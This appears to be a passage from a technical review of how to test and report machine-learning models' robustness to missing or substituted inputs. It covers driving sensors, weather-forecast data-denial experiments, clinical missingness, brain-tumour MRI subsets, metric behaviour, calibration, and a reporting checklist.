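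Robots can succeed without attending to language, and a baseline with reduced input helps explain why. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of runs across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one trained with them. The difference was only about 3 points because the scene usually showed what to do. Hou and Zhao (2026) note in *LangGap* that common benchmarks assign only one task to each arrangement of objects. When they varied the task but kept the arrangement the same, π0.5 largely ignored the instructions. A home robot may likewise need to do many different tasks at the same kitchen table.

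### Losing a camera or lidar in driving

Tests of driving perception usually remove a whole sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a system that combines cameras and lidar to locate objects in three dimensions. Its developers hid sensors during training with a probability of 0.15, then removed each one completely at test time. The table shows how much of the full system's score remained.

| Sensor lost | Overall detection score kept | Mean average precision kept |
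|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Lidar | 79.7% | 67.3% |

Lidar matters more here because it measures distance directly. *MambaFusion* concludes that the system keeps the safety margins needed for fault-tolerant driving, but the test can't support that, because no vehicle acted on the detections and missing a car parked across the street lowers precision as much as missing one directly ahead. The comparison also lacks a camera-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of the one-third loss in precision a dedicated camera system would have avoided.

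*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) has a design closer to what is needed. A simulated car drives each route with its camera, its lidar or both corrupted, and its score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. A car that stops early therefore scores poorly even if it commits no infractions, because it completes little of the route. Each fault lasts for the whole route, so the design can't show what happens when a sensor fails partway through a drive.

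### Withholding weather observations

Weather forecasters have a well-established way to test how large systems in daily use perform when an input is removed. In an observing-system experiment, or data-denial experiment, they run a forecasting system over a past period with all its observations, then again without one type. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) explains that the difference in forecast skill measures the value of the missing data, and that these experiments can serve as a standard for checking quicker methods. Both runs cover the same real weather, so an unusually predictable season can't distort the comparison.

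In *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tested two of its forecasting systems, the IFS and the AIFS. The IFS simulates the atmosphere with physical equations, while the AIFS learned from past weather. Both start from a gridded estimate of the current atmosphere, called an analysis, which the IFS produces from observations and its previous forecast. ECMWF withheld four types of observation in turn over six months in 2022 and 2023, without retraining the AIFS.

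Removing all ground, balloon and aircraft data did most harm in the Northern Hemisphere, and removing satellite microwave data did most harm in the Southern. Each of these losses made the AIFS's five-day forecast about as good as its forecast for five days and six hours had been. With all observations, the AIFS was ahead of the IFS by about half a day in the north and a full day in the south, so it kept most of its advantage.

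The AIFS's error usually grew by a larger percentage than the IFS's. For high-altitude tropical winds at day five, the percentage increase was at least twice as large for the AIFS when any of three observation types was missing. Part of this difference arises because the AIFS's errors were mostly 10 to 25 percent smaller to begin with, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage. But that would raise the percentage by a third at most.

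ECMWF offers two explanations, which correspond closely to information loss and mismatch penalty. A more accurate model has fewer errors of its own, so errors in the starting data matter more. The AIFS also trained on analyses made from a fuller set of observations, and removing observations changes the character of the analyses. Without ground, balloon and aircraft data, average sea-level pressure in the analyses fell by up to 2 hectopascals at high latitudes. Fine-tuning the AIFS on the reduced analyses would give a baseline for separating the two causes, but ECMWF hasn't done this yet.

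An earlier upgrade at the centre showed that a mismatch between training and deployment inputs can by itself make forecasts worse. When a new version of the IFS began producing more accurate analyses, the AIFS initially made worse forecasts from them and recovered only after fine-tuning. Information loss can't explain the decline in accuracy, because the inputs had improved.

#### Learning directly from observations

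The AIFS never receives a blank input, because the IFS always delivers a complete analysis. The centre's experimental AI-DOP system lacks this protection because it learns to forecast directly from observations. McNally, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone*, withheld data from an early version without retraining it and found it less robust than the IFS. ECMWF later put some of the losses at up to a hundred times those of the IFS, though this ratio is only a rough guide because the two systems used different sets of observations. The developers expect training with simulated dropouts to make AI-DOP more robust.

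In the same tests, McNally and colleagues trained one version of AI-DOP with data from a microwave instrument on the Metop-A satellite and another without it, then compared forecasts from a period when the instrument supplied no data. The version trained with the instrument's data did better, so the mismatch penalty appears to be negative in this case. A sensor can therefore be worth including in training even if it will no longer be available at deployment.

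The choice of fill value matters in weather models too. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) withholds a data stream by setting its encoding to zero. The model also receives zeros wherever a satellite's path leaves a gap, so zeros at any one location are familiar, but a stream that is zero across the whole globe may not be.

### Outages that nobody staged

In spring 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, which cut the number of aircraft weather reports used at ECMWF by about three quarters. An earlier experiment on data from early 2019 had found that removing all aircraft reports made 12-hour forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere 12 percent worse for wind and 9 percent worse for temperature near cruising altitude.

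The effect of the real loss was much harder to measure. MPR News (2020) quoted a study by Chen that compared forecasts from March to May 2020 with those from the same months of 2017 to 2019 and found that they had become significantly worse. But Ingleby (2021) found no clear effect in the scores of eight forecasting centres, and listed reasons why such comparisons mislead. More than a quarter of the aircraft data was still arriving, new satellite data had become available, the centres had upgraded their systems, and some years are easier to forecast than others. Most importantly, there was no control forecast for 2020 with normal aircraft data.

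Ingleby cites an experiment in which 20 percent of aircraft reports provided more than 20 percent of the benefit of the full set. Losing three quarters of the reports should therefore reduce the benefit by less than three quarters.

The denial experiment is better evidence of what aircraft data contribute, because it has a control. The real outage shows that forecasters respond to a loss by finding other data, a response the experiment left out. Neither is evidence of how a learned model would have coped, since the AIFS entered operation only in 2025.

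#### A failed radar satellite

Sentinel-1B, one of a pair of European radar satellites, stopped supplying data on December 23, 2021 because of a power supply fault. Terrascope's *Impact of Sentinel-1B failure* reports that one Belgian data service continued to provide its standard radar images, but only from Sentinel-1A. Products that compare images taken six days apart were more vulnerable, because a single satellite needs twelve days to repeat its path.

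These details describe the supply of data, not the loss of accuracy in models that map crops or sea ice. A simple before-and-after comparison wouldn't isolate that loss either, because operators changed Sentinel-1A's observation plan to suit key users and Canadian radar satellites increased their coverage of sea ice, as Potin reports. A cleaner test, with the same design as a weather-denial experiment, would delete Sentinel-1B's images from a period when both Sentinel-1 satellites worked and rerun the model.

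#### Driver assistance without radar

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to Just Auto, Tesla added software during the transition to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The software acts as a mask by signaling that an input can't be trusted.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, detects poor visibility and warns the driver appropriately. The agency's summary reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has since upgraded the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.

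Crash reports can reveal failures that no tester thought to simulate. In several of the nine Tesla crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. But the count doesn't measure the effect of removing radar. That would require crash rates for similar cars with and without radar, in similar visibility and with comparable software. The count also isn't adjusted for exposure, such as the distance driven in fog or glare, and Electrek reports that Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes.

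### Why clinical tests go missing

Hospital records have many natural gaps, but doctors order tests for particular reasons, so patients without a result differ from those with one. Randomly hiding results from a complete dataset removes this link between the patient and whether a result is missing.

In a made-up example, 2,000 of 10,000 patients look seriously ill, and 20 percent of them die. Of the other 8,000, 1 percent die. Doctors order a blood test for 90 percent of the patients who look ill and 10 percent of the rest, and the records don't show how ill anyone looked.

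| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered | 2,600 | 368 | 14.2% |
| Test not ordered | 7,400 | 112 | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

A model trained on these records learns to associate a missing result with a 1.5 percent risk. If a tester gives everyone the test and then hides 74 percent of the results at random, the same share is missing as in the real records, but the patients with hidden results have a 4.8 percent risk, so the learned association no longer holds.

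The right test depends on the expected failure. If the laboratory's analyser breaks down, nobody gets a result, and the model assigns everyone a risk of 1.5 percent when the true average is 4.8 percent. Deleting recorded results simulates this well. Testing on ordinary held-out records would miss the problem, because results are missing from them in the same pattern as in training. If another hospital may order laboratory tests differently, the tester needs records from that hospital.

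Dropout training can also obscure why a test result is missing. If developers hide half of the recorded results during training and mark them the same way as tests never ordered, the average risk among patients with a missing result becomes 3.4 percent. That is too high for patients whose doctors saw no need for the test and too low during a breakdown. A mask with separate codes for "not ordered" and "ordered but unavailable" avoids the problem.

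Records from a second hospital also have confounders, because ordering habits, patients and treatments may all differ at once. When Zhou and colleagues' adjustment failed between two hospitals, for example, we can't tell from the failure which difference caused it.

With natural gaps, the missing values are also unknown. If no doctor ordered a test, a tester can't compare the model's predictions for the same patient with and without the result. Restricting the study to patients with complete records makes this comparison possible, but those patients tend to be the ones whose doctors were most worried. If the test is cheap and carries little risk, a hospital could instead order it for a random sample of patients who would not otherwise have had it.

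## Which degradation curves and baselines to report

Brain tumour segmentation has the most settled conventions for reporting missing inputs. The task is to outline a tumour in a magnetic resonance scan, which normally has four sequences (images of the same head taken with different scanner settings): T1, T2, FLAIR, and T1 repeated after an injection of contrast agent. Some patients can't have the injection, some blur an image by moving, and some hospitals skip a sequence to save time.

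Four sequences have 15 non-empty subsets, and recent papers such as *D3Seg* (2026) print a score for each. The usual score is Dice, which measures the overlap between the predicted outline $P$ and the expert's outline $G$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}.$$

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Such a table is also the right starting point for other tasks, but it usually lacks the baselines needed to interpret it.

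### A score and a baseline for every subset

The harm depends on which inputs are missing, not just how many. *CCSD* (2025) plots average Dice against the number of sequences present, which can hide large differences between sequences. With FLAIR alone, its model scored 90.40 percent on the whole tumour, well above its average of 86.47 over all subsets. Inputs can also share weaknesses. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *No Modality Left Behind* that plain T1 and T2 each show the part of a tumour that takes up contrast agent poorly, and that combining them helps little.

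Each subset also needs a reduced-input baseline. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2023), in *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data*, show that this is feasible. Using scans of 1,251 people, they trained two networks for each of the 15 subsets of four MRI sequences, one to find the whole tumour and one to label its tissue types. Training all 30 networks took about 13 days on eight graphics processors. Whole-tumour Dice ranged from 0.907 with one sequence to 0.945 with all four, so losing the information in three sequences lowered Dice by at most 0.038.

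A network trained only on complete scans can do far worse. *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* describes one such network, tested on 20 patients from one hospital. Deleting plain T1 left the median Dice at 0.66, but deleting T2 lowered it to 0.30 and deleting FLAIR to 0.13. The two studies used different patients, so the difference between their scores is not a proper mismatch penalty, but it does suggest that most of the drop was avoidable.

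A baseline trained on fewer modalities can beat the full model. In *Brain tumor segmentation using deep learning*, networks trained on only FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1 slightly outperformed those trained on all four sequences.

With many modalities, testing every subset is impractical. One of Rheude and colleagues' datasets has 23 modalities, which form more than eight million subsets. A reasonable sample would include every subset missing one modality, each modality alone, the combinations that occur in use, and some random others. The tester should report how the subsets were chosen.

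Baselines take more compute than scores because each must be trained, so a developer might train them only for the missing inputs that are most common or cause the largest drops. Even a baseline that takes little compute to train is useful, because if any model using only the remaining inputs beats the full model after removal, at least the difference between their scores was avoidable.

### How often each subset occurs

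The plain average over subsets contains a hidden assumption about how often inputs fail. Suppose each of $n$ modalities fails independently with probability $p$, and leave out cases where nothing remains. If $s(S)$ is the score on subset $S$, the expected score is

$$\bar{s}(p) = \frac{1}{1-p^n}\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} p^{\,n-|S|}(1-p)^{|S|}\, s(S).$$

At $p = 0.5$ every subset gets the same weight, so the plain average describes a system whose sensors each fail half the time.

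In *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025) show how much the weights matter. They tested five models, all trained on complete data, that label every pixel of simulated driving scenes from an ordinary camera, a depth sensor, an event camera (which records changes in brightness) and lidar. The score is mean intersection over union, another measure of overlap, averaged over 25 kinds of object and scaled from 0 to 100.

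| Model | Plain average | Expected, 10% failure | Expected, 5% failure | Worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 37.90 | 60.41 | 63.38 | **2.86** |
| GeminiFusion | 37.07 | 60.62 | 63.77 | 1.70 |
| MAGIC | **44.97** | 62.68 | 64.47 | 1.62 |
| MAGIC++ | 44.85 | **63.52** | 65.50 | 1.64 |
| StitchFusion | 41.98 | 63.29 | **65.80** | 1.59 |

A different method scores best in each column. The paper's text reports the highest plain average for MAGIC++, but MAGIC has the highest when the average is computed from the paper's 15 scores. For sensors that fail 5 percent of the time, StitchFusion is the best choice, even though its plain average is three points below the leaders'.

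The formula assumes that sensors fail independently, which is doubtful when they share a power supply or get wet in the same storm. Counts of missing inputs from real use are better. In the external test set of *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences*, 44 of 158 patients with glioblastoma had incomplete scans, compared with 55 of 69 with lower-grade tumours, so one set of weights for all patients would misrepresent both groups.

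### Two horizontal axes

"Fifty percent missing" can mean that half the examples lack the whole modality, or that every example lacks half of it. These two cases produce very different degradation curves, and for many metrics the first curve adds no new information.

To see why, let example $i$ score $a_i$ with the modality and $b_i$ without it. For accuracy, each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a tester removes the modality from each of $N$ examples with probability $q$, whatever the example contains, the expected average is

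$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-q)\,a_i + q\,b_i\big] = (1-q)\,\bar{a} + q\,\bar{b}.$$

The averages with the modality ($\bar{a}$) and without it ($\bar{b}$) don't depend on $q$, the fraction of examples missing it, so the curve is a straight line between them. A measured curve deviates from this line only because of which examples happened to lose the modality. Running the test at 10, 20 and 30 percent wastes computing time, because the two endpoints already determine the line.

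The proof applies only to a frozen model that processes each example separately, so it doesn't cover models that developers retrain for each rate or that adapt during the test. Word error rate follows the same line because the number of words spoken in each clip is fixed. This is why the camera-off result in the Google experiments came within 0.02 points of the average of its endpoints.

When several modalities can fail independently, the curve against $p$ bends, but we can still compute it from the subset table using the formula for $\bar{s}(p)$. For any model that processes each clip separately, the accuracy curves in MissMAC-Bench, the emotion-recognition benchmark by Lin and colleagues, could therefore be computed from seven subset scores.

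#### Metrics that bend

F1 is not an average over examples. With $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

Each count changes linearly with $q$, but the ratio of two linear functions is usually a curve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. With complete inputs, a model finds 80 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.80. Without the modality, it predicts that everyone is healthy, and its F1 is 0. When half the patients lack the modality, it finds 40 and raises 10 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.53, whereas a straight line would give 0.40. F1 changes linearly only if removing the modality leaves the number of positive predictions unchanged.

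AUROC compares pairs of examples, one positive and one negative, and either member of a pair may be incomplete. In a large test set its expected value is

$$(1-q)^2 A_{cc} + q(1-q)(A_{cm} + A_{mc}) + q^2 A_{mm},$$

where $A_{cm}$ is the chance that a complete positive ranks above a negative with the modality missing, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The mixed pairs can cause a failure that neither endpoint reveals. Say a model gives ill patients a risk of 0.6 and healthy ones 0.4 with complete inputs, but 0.3 and 0.1 when a test is missing. AUROC is a perfect 1 at both ends. With half the patients missing the test, it falls to 0.75, because ill patients without the test rank below healthy patients with it. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to see first would have exactly this problem, so here the intermediate points are worth measuring.

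#### Loss within each example

No such shortcut exists for the share of each example that is missing. Liao and colleagues also zeroed random parts of the depth, event and lidar data while leaving the ordinary camera images unchanged.

| Share of depth, event and lidar data lost | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 66.10 | 43.96 | 42.90 | 42.77 | 42.72 |
| StitchFusion | 68.20 | 47.19 | 41.21 | 37.18 | 30.93 |

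For MAGIC, 95 percent of the total drop occurs by the time a quarter of the data is missing, whereas the speech recogniser coped with random frame loss until the last quarter. Perhaps scattered zeros make a depth image misleading, while a completely blank one is easy for MAGIC to ignore. StitchFusion does better than MAGIC with a quarter of the data missing but worse with half missing, so their curves cross.

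Each pattern of loss needs its own curve, because losing a block of video does more harm than losing scattered frames. Chang and colleagues' ordering test, which checks whether extra input ever makes the result worse, is easy to apply to these curves. If reduced-input baselines for the intermediate points take too many resources, a baseline at total loss is the minimum to report.

### Two models with the same average

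Consider two invented models, tested with increasing shares of one modality missing from every example. A reduced-input baseline scores 72.

| Share of each example lost | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 60 |
| Model B | 82 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 75 |

The averages are 79.6 and 79.2, close enough to call a tie, but few users would be indifferent between these models. If losses are partial and similar across examples, A is better until about two thirds of the modality is gone. If the modality is always either complete or wholly absent, only the endpoints count. With a share $q$ of examples missing it, A scores $90 - 30q$ and B scores $82 - 7q$, so A is better until

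$$q = \frac{8}{23} \approx 0.35.$$

The baseline adds a third option, which a table that only ranked A against B would not show. At total loss, A has a mismatch penalty of 12 points, while B beats the baseline by 3. A developer could run A when the modality is present and switch to the baseline when it is absent, which gives $90 - 18q$. This beats B until about 73 percent of examples lack the modality. Switching from A to B instead would score higher, at $90 - 15q$, if the system can detect the loss and has room for both models.

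### What the summary scores hide

Researchers often compress a curve or subset table into one or two numbers. Applied to the invented models, the common summaries disagree.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five scores | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| Area under the curve | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| Worst case | 60 | 75 |
| Share of full-input score retained at total loss | 67% | 91% |
| Standard deviation of the five scores | 10.9 | 2.5 |

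The mean depends on which conditions the tester happened to include. Adding a test at 90 percent loss would favour B without any change in either model.

The worst-case score suits systems where one bad failure is intolerable, but a condition that no model can handle may determine it. In the driving benchmark, every model is nearly useless with only lidar or only the event camera. CMNeXt has the best worst-case score, 2.86, despite having the second-lowest plain average. McKinzie and colleagues' $P$ and $R$ are a mean and a worst case, and have the same weaknesses. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. If 15 subsets had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest measured score would be about 1.7 points too low on average.

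Area under the curve handles unevenly spaced test points better than the mean, but papers calculate it over different ranges. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses missing rates from 0 to 1, while *Modality-Collaborative Transformer with Hybrid Feature Reconstruction for Robust Emotion Recognition* (2023) stops at 0.9. *Efficient Multimodal Transformer with Dual-Level Feature Restoration for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2022) uses 0.1 to 1.0 on two datasets and 0.1 to 0.5 on a third. A model with a constant score of 80 would get areas of 80, 72, 72 and 32 over these four ranges, respectively.

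Dividing the area under a curve by the width of the range puts areas on the same scale, but the ranking can still depend on which range is used. A has the larger area from 0 to 100 percent loss, while B has the larger area from 25 to 100 percent, by 78.7 to 78.0 after dividing by the width. If the horizontal axis is the share of examples missing a modality, the area under an accuracy curve from 0 to 1 is just the average of its two endpoints.

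The retained fraction favors models with low starting scores, and it depends on which score is treated as zero. On the invented task, A keeps 67 percent of its score at total loss, but if guessing would score 50, it keeps only 25 percent of its advantage over guessing.

#### Steady but poor

Lin and colleagues summarise each method by its mean score across missing-data conditions, which they call "competence", and the standard deviation of those scores, which they call "resilience", where lower means steadier. Plotting both is better than giving either alone, but readers may treat a low deviation as good in itself because it is called "resilience".

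One of the paper's own results shows the danger. DCCA, a method that looks for correlated features across modalities, was paired with a large language encoder and tested on MELD, a set of clips from the television series *Friends* with seven emotion labels. It scored 48.1 percent accuracy and a weighted F1 of 31.3 in all five conditions the paper reports, from complete inputs to the most severe loss, so its variation is zero.

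A model would get these scores by giving the same answer every time. If a model always predicts one label and is right with frequency $a$, its weighted F1 is $2a^2/(1+a)$, which is between 31.2 and 31.3 percent when $a$ is 48.1 percent. DCCA had almost certainly learned to label every clip with the most common emotion. CRA, which reconstructs missing inputs, was more accurate in all five conditions, but its accuracy varied from 48.5 to 62.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Ranking the models by how little their accuracy varies would therefore put DCCA first, even though its predictions are useless.

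#### The rule against training for the test

MissMAC-Bench's rule against anticipated missingness stops developers from training on the missing rates or masks that the test will use. Developers can still hide inputs during training, and five of the tested methods train on randomly masked data. Two others, CPM-Net and GCNet, need to know the missingness pattern in advance. The benchmark includes them as exceptions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest. If developers train for a known pattern, the report should give the training rates beside the test rates and add at least one test with a pattern that training did not include.

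### Unequal missing rates

*MissBench* shows how much results can depend on which modality is missing. It compares tests in which sound, vision and language are each missing 30 percent of the time with tests in which their rates are 10, 20 and 60 percent, which gives the same average. The table gives accuracy at telling positive from negative opinions on the CMU-MOSI dataset.

| Method | 30% each | 10%, 20%, 60% |
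|---|---|---|
| Ada2I | 70.40 | 57.47 |
| MCE | 69.97 | 63.35 |
| RedCore | 68.75 | 62.87 |
| OGM-GE | 68.24 | 59.76 |
| GCNet | 67.59 | 64.33 |
| MMIN | 67.20 | 61.80 |

Ada2I falls from first place to last, and GCNet rises from fifth to first. The differences among the leaders are within the variation between runs, but Ada2I's 13-point drop is larger than that variation.

Much of the decline is probably due to lost information rather than to the unequal rates themselves, because language carries most of the sentiment in these clips and the unequal test removes it twice as often. Reversing the rates, so that language is missing least often, would help separate the two explanations. The methods were also trained with the same masks used in the test, so these results show how they perform when the pattern of missing inputs is known in advance.

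The nominal missing rates also need checking. *MissBench* never removes all three inputs from an example, so its actual rates are lower than the stated ones. In its most severe setting, the stated rates of 40, 80 and 90 percent are actually about 16, 72 and 86 percent, and the largest gap, 40 versus 16, is for sound.

*MissBench* proposes an additional score, the Modality Equity Index, for how evenly a model relies on its inputs. For each modality, it divides the average drop across subsets without that modality by the standard deviation of those drops, then converts the results into shares $p_m$ that add up to one. With $M$ modalities, the index is

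$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\log M + \log \sum_m p_m^2}{\log M}.$$

The paper says that an index of 1 means perfect balance and 0 means that one modality dominates, but the formula gives the reverse, since equal shares make the index 0. The discussion of results uses both readings, so the published values are hard to interpret. The subset scores are safer to rely on.

### Uncertainty and confidence

A table with 15 columns makes it easy to find an impressive difference by chance. Ruffle and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval for each score. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) takes a common shortcut, reporting validation results over three training runs but test results from only one, and warns readers to put less trust in the individual test scores.

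For a mismatch penalty, the interval should be for the difference between the two models' scores. One way to calculate it is to draw test patients at random with replacement, compute both scores on the same draw, and repeat a few thousand times. All scans of one patient should stay together, since they aren't independent. This interval reflects random variation in the choice of patients but not in training, so the developer should also train the full model and the baseline several times each with different random seeds.

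Confidence intervals also don't show how well a model's results would carry over to other data. According to *D3Seg*, researchers have tested brain tumour methods that handle missing sequences almost entirely on gliomas, and mostly on versions of one dataset.

#### Does the model know that it knows less?

When a calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent of them are right. Losing an input should usually lower a model's confidence, but *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) found that classifiers often became more confident when a modality was removed. A simple check is to count how often this happens. Occasional rises are legitimate, because the lost input may have been misleading, but frequent rises suggest that the model is poorly calibrated.

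*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) reviews methods for missing modalities and finds that none of the papers it covers measure calibration after a modality is removed. It proposes a remedy based on conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. To set the cut-off for including a label, a developer takes $n$ labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on and gives each an error score, such as one minus the probability assigned to the correct label. For a 90 percent rate, the cut-off is the score at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, and the set includes every label whose score is no higher.

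The guarantee fails if the cut-off comes from complete examples and the model then receives incomplete ones. Moayedikia therefore calculates a separate cut-off for each subset $s$ of available modalities, so that

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X) \mid S = s\big) \ge 0.9,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set of labels. In tests on synthetic data and three real benchmarks, this kept coverage at its target for every subset with no measurable loss of accuracy.

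Reporting coverage by subset matters because the average can look good while incomplete cases do badly. If two thirds of cases are complete and the prediction sets cover 97 percent of them, the sets could cover only 76 percent of the rest and still reach 90 percent overall. Set size matters too, since a set containing every label is always right. At 90 percent coverage, each subset needs at least nine calibration examples for a usable cut-off, and many more for a stable one. The calibration examples also need to resemble real incomplete cases, so hiding test results at random isn't enough if doctors skip a test for healthier patients.

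If a system can decline to answer, the report should give the share of cases it answers and its accuracy on those cases at each level of input loss. A model that becomes more confident as inputs disappear will decline less often as its answers get worse.

### Reporting a substitution

When speech replaces text, or a picture replaces a typed page, a paired table comparing each item's results in both forms takes the place of the subset table. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions.

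| | Right when spoken | Wrong when spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Right when typed | 700 | 120 |
| Wrong when typed | 60 | 120 |

Accuracy is 82 percent for typed questions and 76 percent for spoken ones. The 6-point gap does not show that 180 questions changed between right and wrong. Using the same questions in both forms also makes the estimate of the gap more precise, with a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the 1.8 that separate sets of questions would have given.

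Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency between runs. If 100 questions also change between two typed runs, modality accounts for only about 80 of the 180. Researchers should also publish the answers so that others can calculate agreement measures such as those in REST.

The degradation curve for a substitution plots results against input quality, such as image resolution or the loudness of background noise. It should show accuracy with direct input, accuracy with a pipeline that transcribes first, and the share of items transcribed correctly, with the score on typed input as a horizontal line. The gap between direct input and the pipeline can change with quality. In the Korean question-answering experiments, the speech model's advantage over the pipeline was about twice as large in the loudest noise as it was on average, and a test on clean recordings would have missed this.

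### A reporting checklist

1. The modalities in training and in testing, including any earlier training stage, and the rates and patterns of any dropout training.
2. What the model receives in place of a missing input, and whether it also receives a mask. *RMMSS* (2025) points out that two lines of work on driving scenes use the same kind of missing-modality score, although one leaves the input out and the other fills it with zeros.
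3. The score with all inputs, and the score for every subset or for a sample chosen by a stated rule.
4. A reduced-input baseline for each important subset, with equal tuning, and the resulting information loss and mismatch penalty.
5. Expected scores weighted by how often each subset occurs in use, or by a stated guess.
6. A curve for each realistic pattern of partial loss, with the horizontal axis defined and at least three points between the ends.
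7. For F1, AUROC and other metrics that aren't averages over examples, a test that mixes complete and incomplete cases.
8. The actual missing rate of each modality, not only the average.
9. Confidence intervals for the differences, and results from several training runs.
10. Calibration by subset and, if the system can decline, the share of cases answered and the accuracy on them.
11. For a substitution, the paired table, a repeated run in the original modality, a transcription baseline and a curve over input quality.
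12. The individual scores behind any mean, area, worst case or standard deviation.

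## Whether mismatch robustness predicts robustness to other shifts

This checklist tests how a model copes with missing or replaced inputs. If the results also predicted how the model would cope with other shifts, such as a new hospital, an unfamiliar accent or a dirty lens, developers could do much less testing. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare many models on both kinds of test and control for overall accuracy, because a better model tends to score higher on everything.

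### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to do this. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. Of these classifiers, 78 were standard models whose developers had made no special effort at robustness. For each shift, they plotted the standard models' accuracy on the shifted images, $\text{acc}_2$, against their accuracy on the ordinary test images, $\text{acc}_1$, and fitted a line $\beta$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that line:

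$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

The line relates the two accuracies after each is rescaled to log-odds, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the original test set ($r^2 = 1.00$), and $r^2$ was between 0.83 and 0.95 on three other datasets. Most techniques intended to make models robust did not lift them above the line.

A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in a given model. For example, classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames, but this training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in one common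 architecture.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs and other tasks, across architectures, training-set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a dataset of tissue images. In the 2020 study, the line bent sharply on a test set of photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Because the line holds only for some shifts, a tester has to check it for each new one.

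In another result from 2020, robustness to synthetic shifts, which testers create by altering existing images, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Deleting the video from a test clip is a synthetic shift in this sense, so it may reveal little about how a model handles any natural shift.

### Drawing a line for missing inputs

*MultiBench* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) applied relative and effective robustness to multimodal models. The benchmark has 15 datasets covering 10 modalities. Some of the imperfections it adds to the inputs affect one modality at a time, such as cropped images or misspelled words, and others affect several together, such as a stretch of time missing from every input. Relative robustness measures accuracy under these imperfections, and effective robustness measures how fast accuracy falls, adjusted for the starting score. Both use a late-fusion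 model as the reference.

Let $a(q)$ be a model's score at imperfection level $q$ and $b(q)$ the reference model's score. In simplified form, the two measures are

$$\text{relative} = \underset{q}{\text{avg}}\,[a(q)-b(q)], \qquad \text{effective} = \underset{q}{\text{avg}}\,\big[(a(q)-a(0))-(b(q)-b(0))\big].$$

A single reference model is convenient, but it provides only one data point, which isn't enough to determine a line. The simplified formula therefore assumes that a more accurate model should lose as many points of accuracy as the reference.

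Ma and colleagues' results on Hateful Memes show how much this assumption matters. Missing text cut early fusion's score from 70.2 to 60.2 and late fusion's from 64.5 to 57.8. Early fusion therefore has a relative robustness of +2.4 and, by the simplified formula, an effective robustness of −3.3. We could instead expect each model to keep the same share of its advantage over guessing, which scores 50. Late fusion kept 54 percent of its advantage. Early fusion would have scored 60.9 if it had kept the same share, so its effective robustness would be only −0.7.

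Fitting a line would show which assumption is right. This requires many ordinary models with a wide range of starting scores, all trained on the same data and without dropout training. Each set of missing inputs also needs its own line. This is a lot of work, which may explain why testers use only one reference model.

Taori and colleagues chose natural shifts with carefully checked labels, so an ideal classifier would do about equally well before and after the shift. No model can do that after losing an input that carried unique information. A plot for missing inputs should therefore include a horizontal line at the score of the reduced-input baseline, to show roughly how much performance a robust model could keep.

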